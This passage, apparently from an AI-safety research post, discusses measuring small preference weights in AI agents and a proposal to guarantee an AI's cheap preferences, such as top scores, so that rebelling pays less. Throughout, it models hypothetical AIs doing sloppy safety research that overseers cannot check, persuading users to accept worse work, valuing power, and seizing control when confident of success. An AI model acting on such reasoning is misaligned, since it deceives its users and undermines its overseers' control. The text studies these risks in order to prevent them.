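A careful measurement of a current network could inform one part of this dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that AIs mostly won't acquire a preference just because their training data mentions the idea. That guess would look weaker if a network gave up task success for its users' sake in tests that ruled out other likely explanations, and nothing in its training had rewarded this.

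A null result would provide almost no evidence about the tiny weights in dispute. In the earlier example, the data showed that the weight was at most 0.014 divided by the benefit to the user. Lowering that limit to a trillionth would require a benefit of 14 billion units, which is more than the number of people alive if each unit is one person's life.

A positive result applies primarily to the concern as the tester described it. An agent may score well on "leave the user satisfied" by writing the payroll function the user asked for, or by persuading the user that rounding wages to the nearest dollar is good enough. The second is a small version of altering people so that they are easier to please. A tester can offer both routes, make persuasion slightly easier, and see which the agent takes. Similar choices could test whether the agent cares about what users say they want or what they would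 approve of if they knew more. Finding a weight under several such descriptions is better evidence of the right concern, though an AI with far more options could still find one where the descriptions conflict in a new way.

The weight also applies only in certain situations. The models that Zhou and Ackerman tested clearly preferred some outcomes to others, but they wrote no better when offered a preferred outcome than when offered no prize. Abels and colleagues were more successful at predicting play in one game from choices in another, but they found that models expressed the same broad priorities differently in different games. If a weight measured by a questionnaire can have no effect on how a model writes an essay, we can't assume that a weight found in a coding task would persist in a model that controlled the world's industry.

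The number of choices required also matters. Suppose a softmax policy picks the considerate option 30% of the time at each choice. If sparing someone takes ten considerate choices in a row, and the choices are independent, the policy will spare them about 6 times in a million.

The tester can get some evidence about the shape of the objectives by repeating an offer at different levels of R1. Suppose an agent with 10 points of task success will give up at most 0.4 of them for a certain benefit to the user. With 1,000 points, it will still give up at most 0.4 for the same benefit if its returns are constant, but up to about 40 if they are logarithmic.

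Gambles are another way to measure the shape. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026, *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*) asked models to choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens in a game and a sure payment of 5 to 15 tokens. If the second ten tokens are worth less to a model than the first ten, it should accept a sure payment of less than 10. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 sure tokens. GPT-5.6 valued it at 9.49, which counts as neutral in the study. Other recent models were also close to neutral, and tended to treat each choice as purely numerical. Claude Opus 5 was more averse to risk and more sensitive to context, but its valuation changed by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure payments were presented together or one at a time.

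Taken at face value, the trend towards risk neutrality suggests that a small weight can't be relied on, because it has no effect when returns are constant. But the models were playing for tokens in a hypothetical game. Mikaelson and colleagues add that a low valuation can reflect a dislike of uncertainty as well as diminishing returns, and that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict what it does as an agent.

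### Satisfying cheap preferences first

Developers can give a small weight more influence by reducing what competes with it. The guaranteed payment used earlier as a test comes from Redwood Research's 2026 proposal to routinely meet an AI's easily satisfied preferences. Its main example is an AI that mostly wants to help but also wants high scores, and does sloppy safety research because people can't check the work well enough to mark it down.

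Under the proposal, developers give this AI the top score after every task unless they catch it undermining their control, perhaps with a small bonus for good work. They can use the score to compute a training update that they never apply to the version in use, so they give up little by granting it. The AI's desire for a score is then nearly satisfied and competes less with its desire to help. The AI also has something to lose by rebelling. If the guarantee is worth 99% of the best it could get by seizing control, and it is 90% sure that the developers will honor the guarantee, rebelling makes sense only if it expects to succeed more than 89% of the time.

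The plan depends on an R1 that can be nearly filled. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) suggests training AIs to have that shape, so that they get less and less out of additional money or computing power. In its main example, an AI with m dollars has a utility of

u(m) = 1 − e^(−0.01m)

which never exceeds 1. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, gets nothing if it fails, and is 51% sure that people would honour an offer of payment. Rebelling is worth 0.5, so the payment has to satisfy 0.51 × u(m) > 0.5, and about $394 is enough. Spread out at a 10% discount rate, this comes to roughly 10 cents a day. An AI with constant returns and the same beliefs would want 98% of the universe.

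The shape doesn't have to be so extreme. If the 0.01 in the formula were 10,000 times smaller, the payment would be about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which Forethought considers affordable for very capable AIs. Making the constant much larger would be a mistake, because the AI would steal $10 with near certainty instead of waiting for a larger payment that might not come.

Suppose an AI with the utility function above also cares about people, and each dollar spent on them is worth one billionth of a point to it. The AI would keep about $1,612 for itself. After that, another dollar of its own would add less than a billionth of a point, so it would spend everything else on people. But if it also valued power at two billionths of a point per dollar, it would spend all the remaining money on power and none on people.

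Redwood Research warns of the same danger. If 90% of an AI's motivation takes few resources to satisfy and 10% is ambitious and misaligned, then once the 90% is satisfied, the 10% largely determines what the AI does. The AI would still have a reason to behave while it feared that its developers would stop satisfying the 90%, but not once it was confident of taking over. The proposal is therefore meant for AIs that can't yet overpower their developers.

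Meeting an AI's easily satisfied preferences has practical drawbacks too. An AI with a guaranteed score may give up earlier on hard problems. Training it to keep trying could make it harder to satisfy, much as people get used to a higher income. Some preferences also can't be tested with repeated offers. If an AI wants its parameters stored permanently, developers can't honestly promise this in some runs and not in others, because they will either store them or not. Above all, developers need to know what the AI will pursue once its easily satisfied preferences are met, so they have to measure its other small weights first, including the unwelcome ones.
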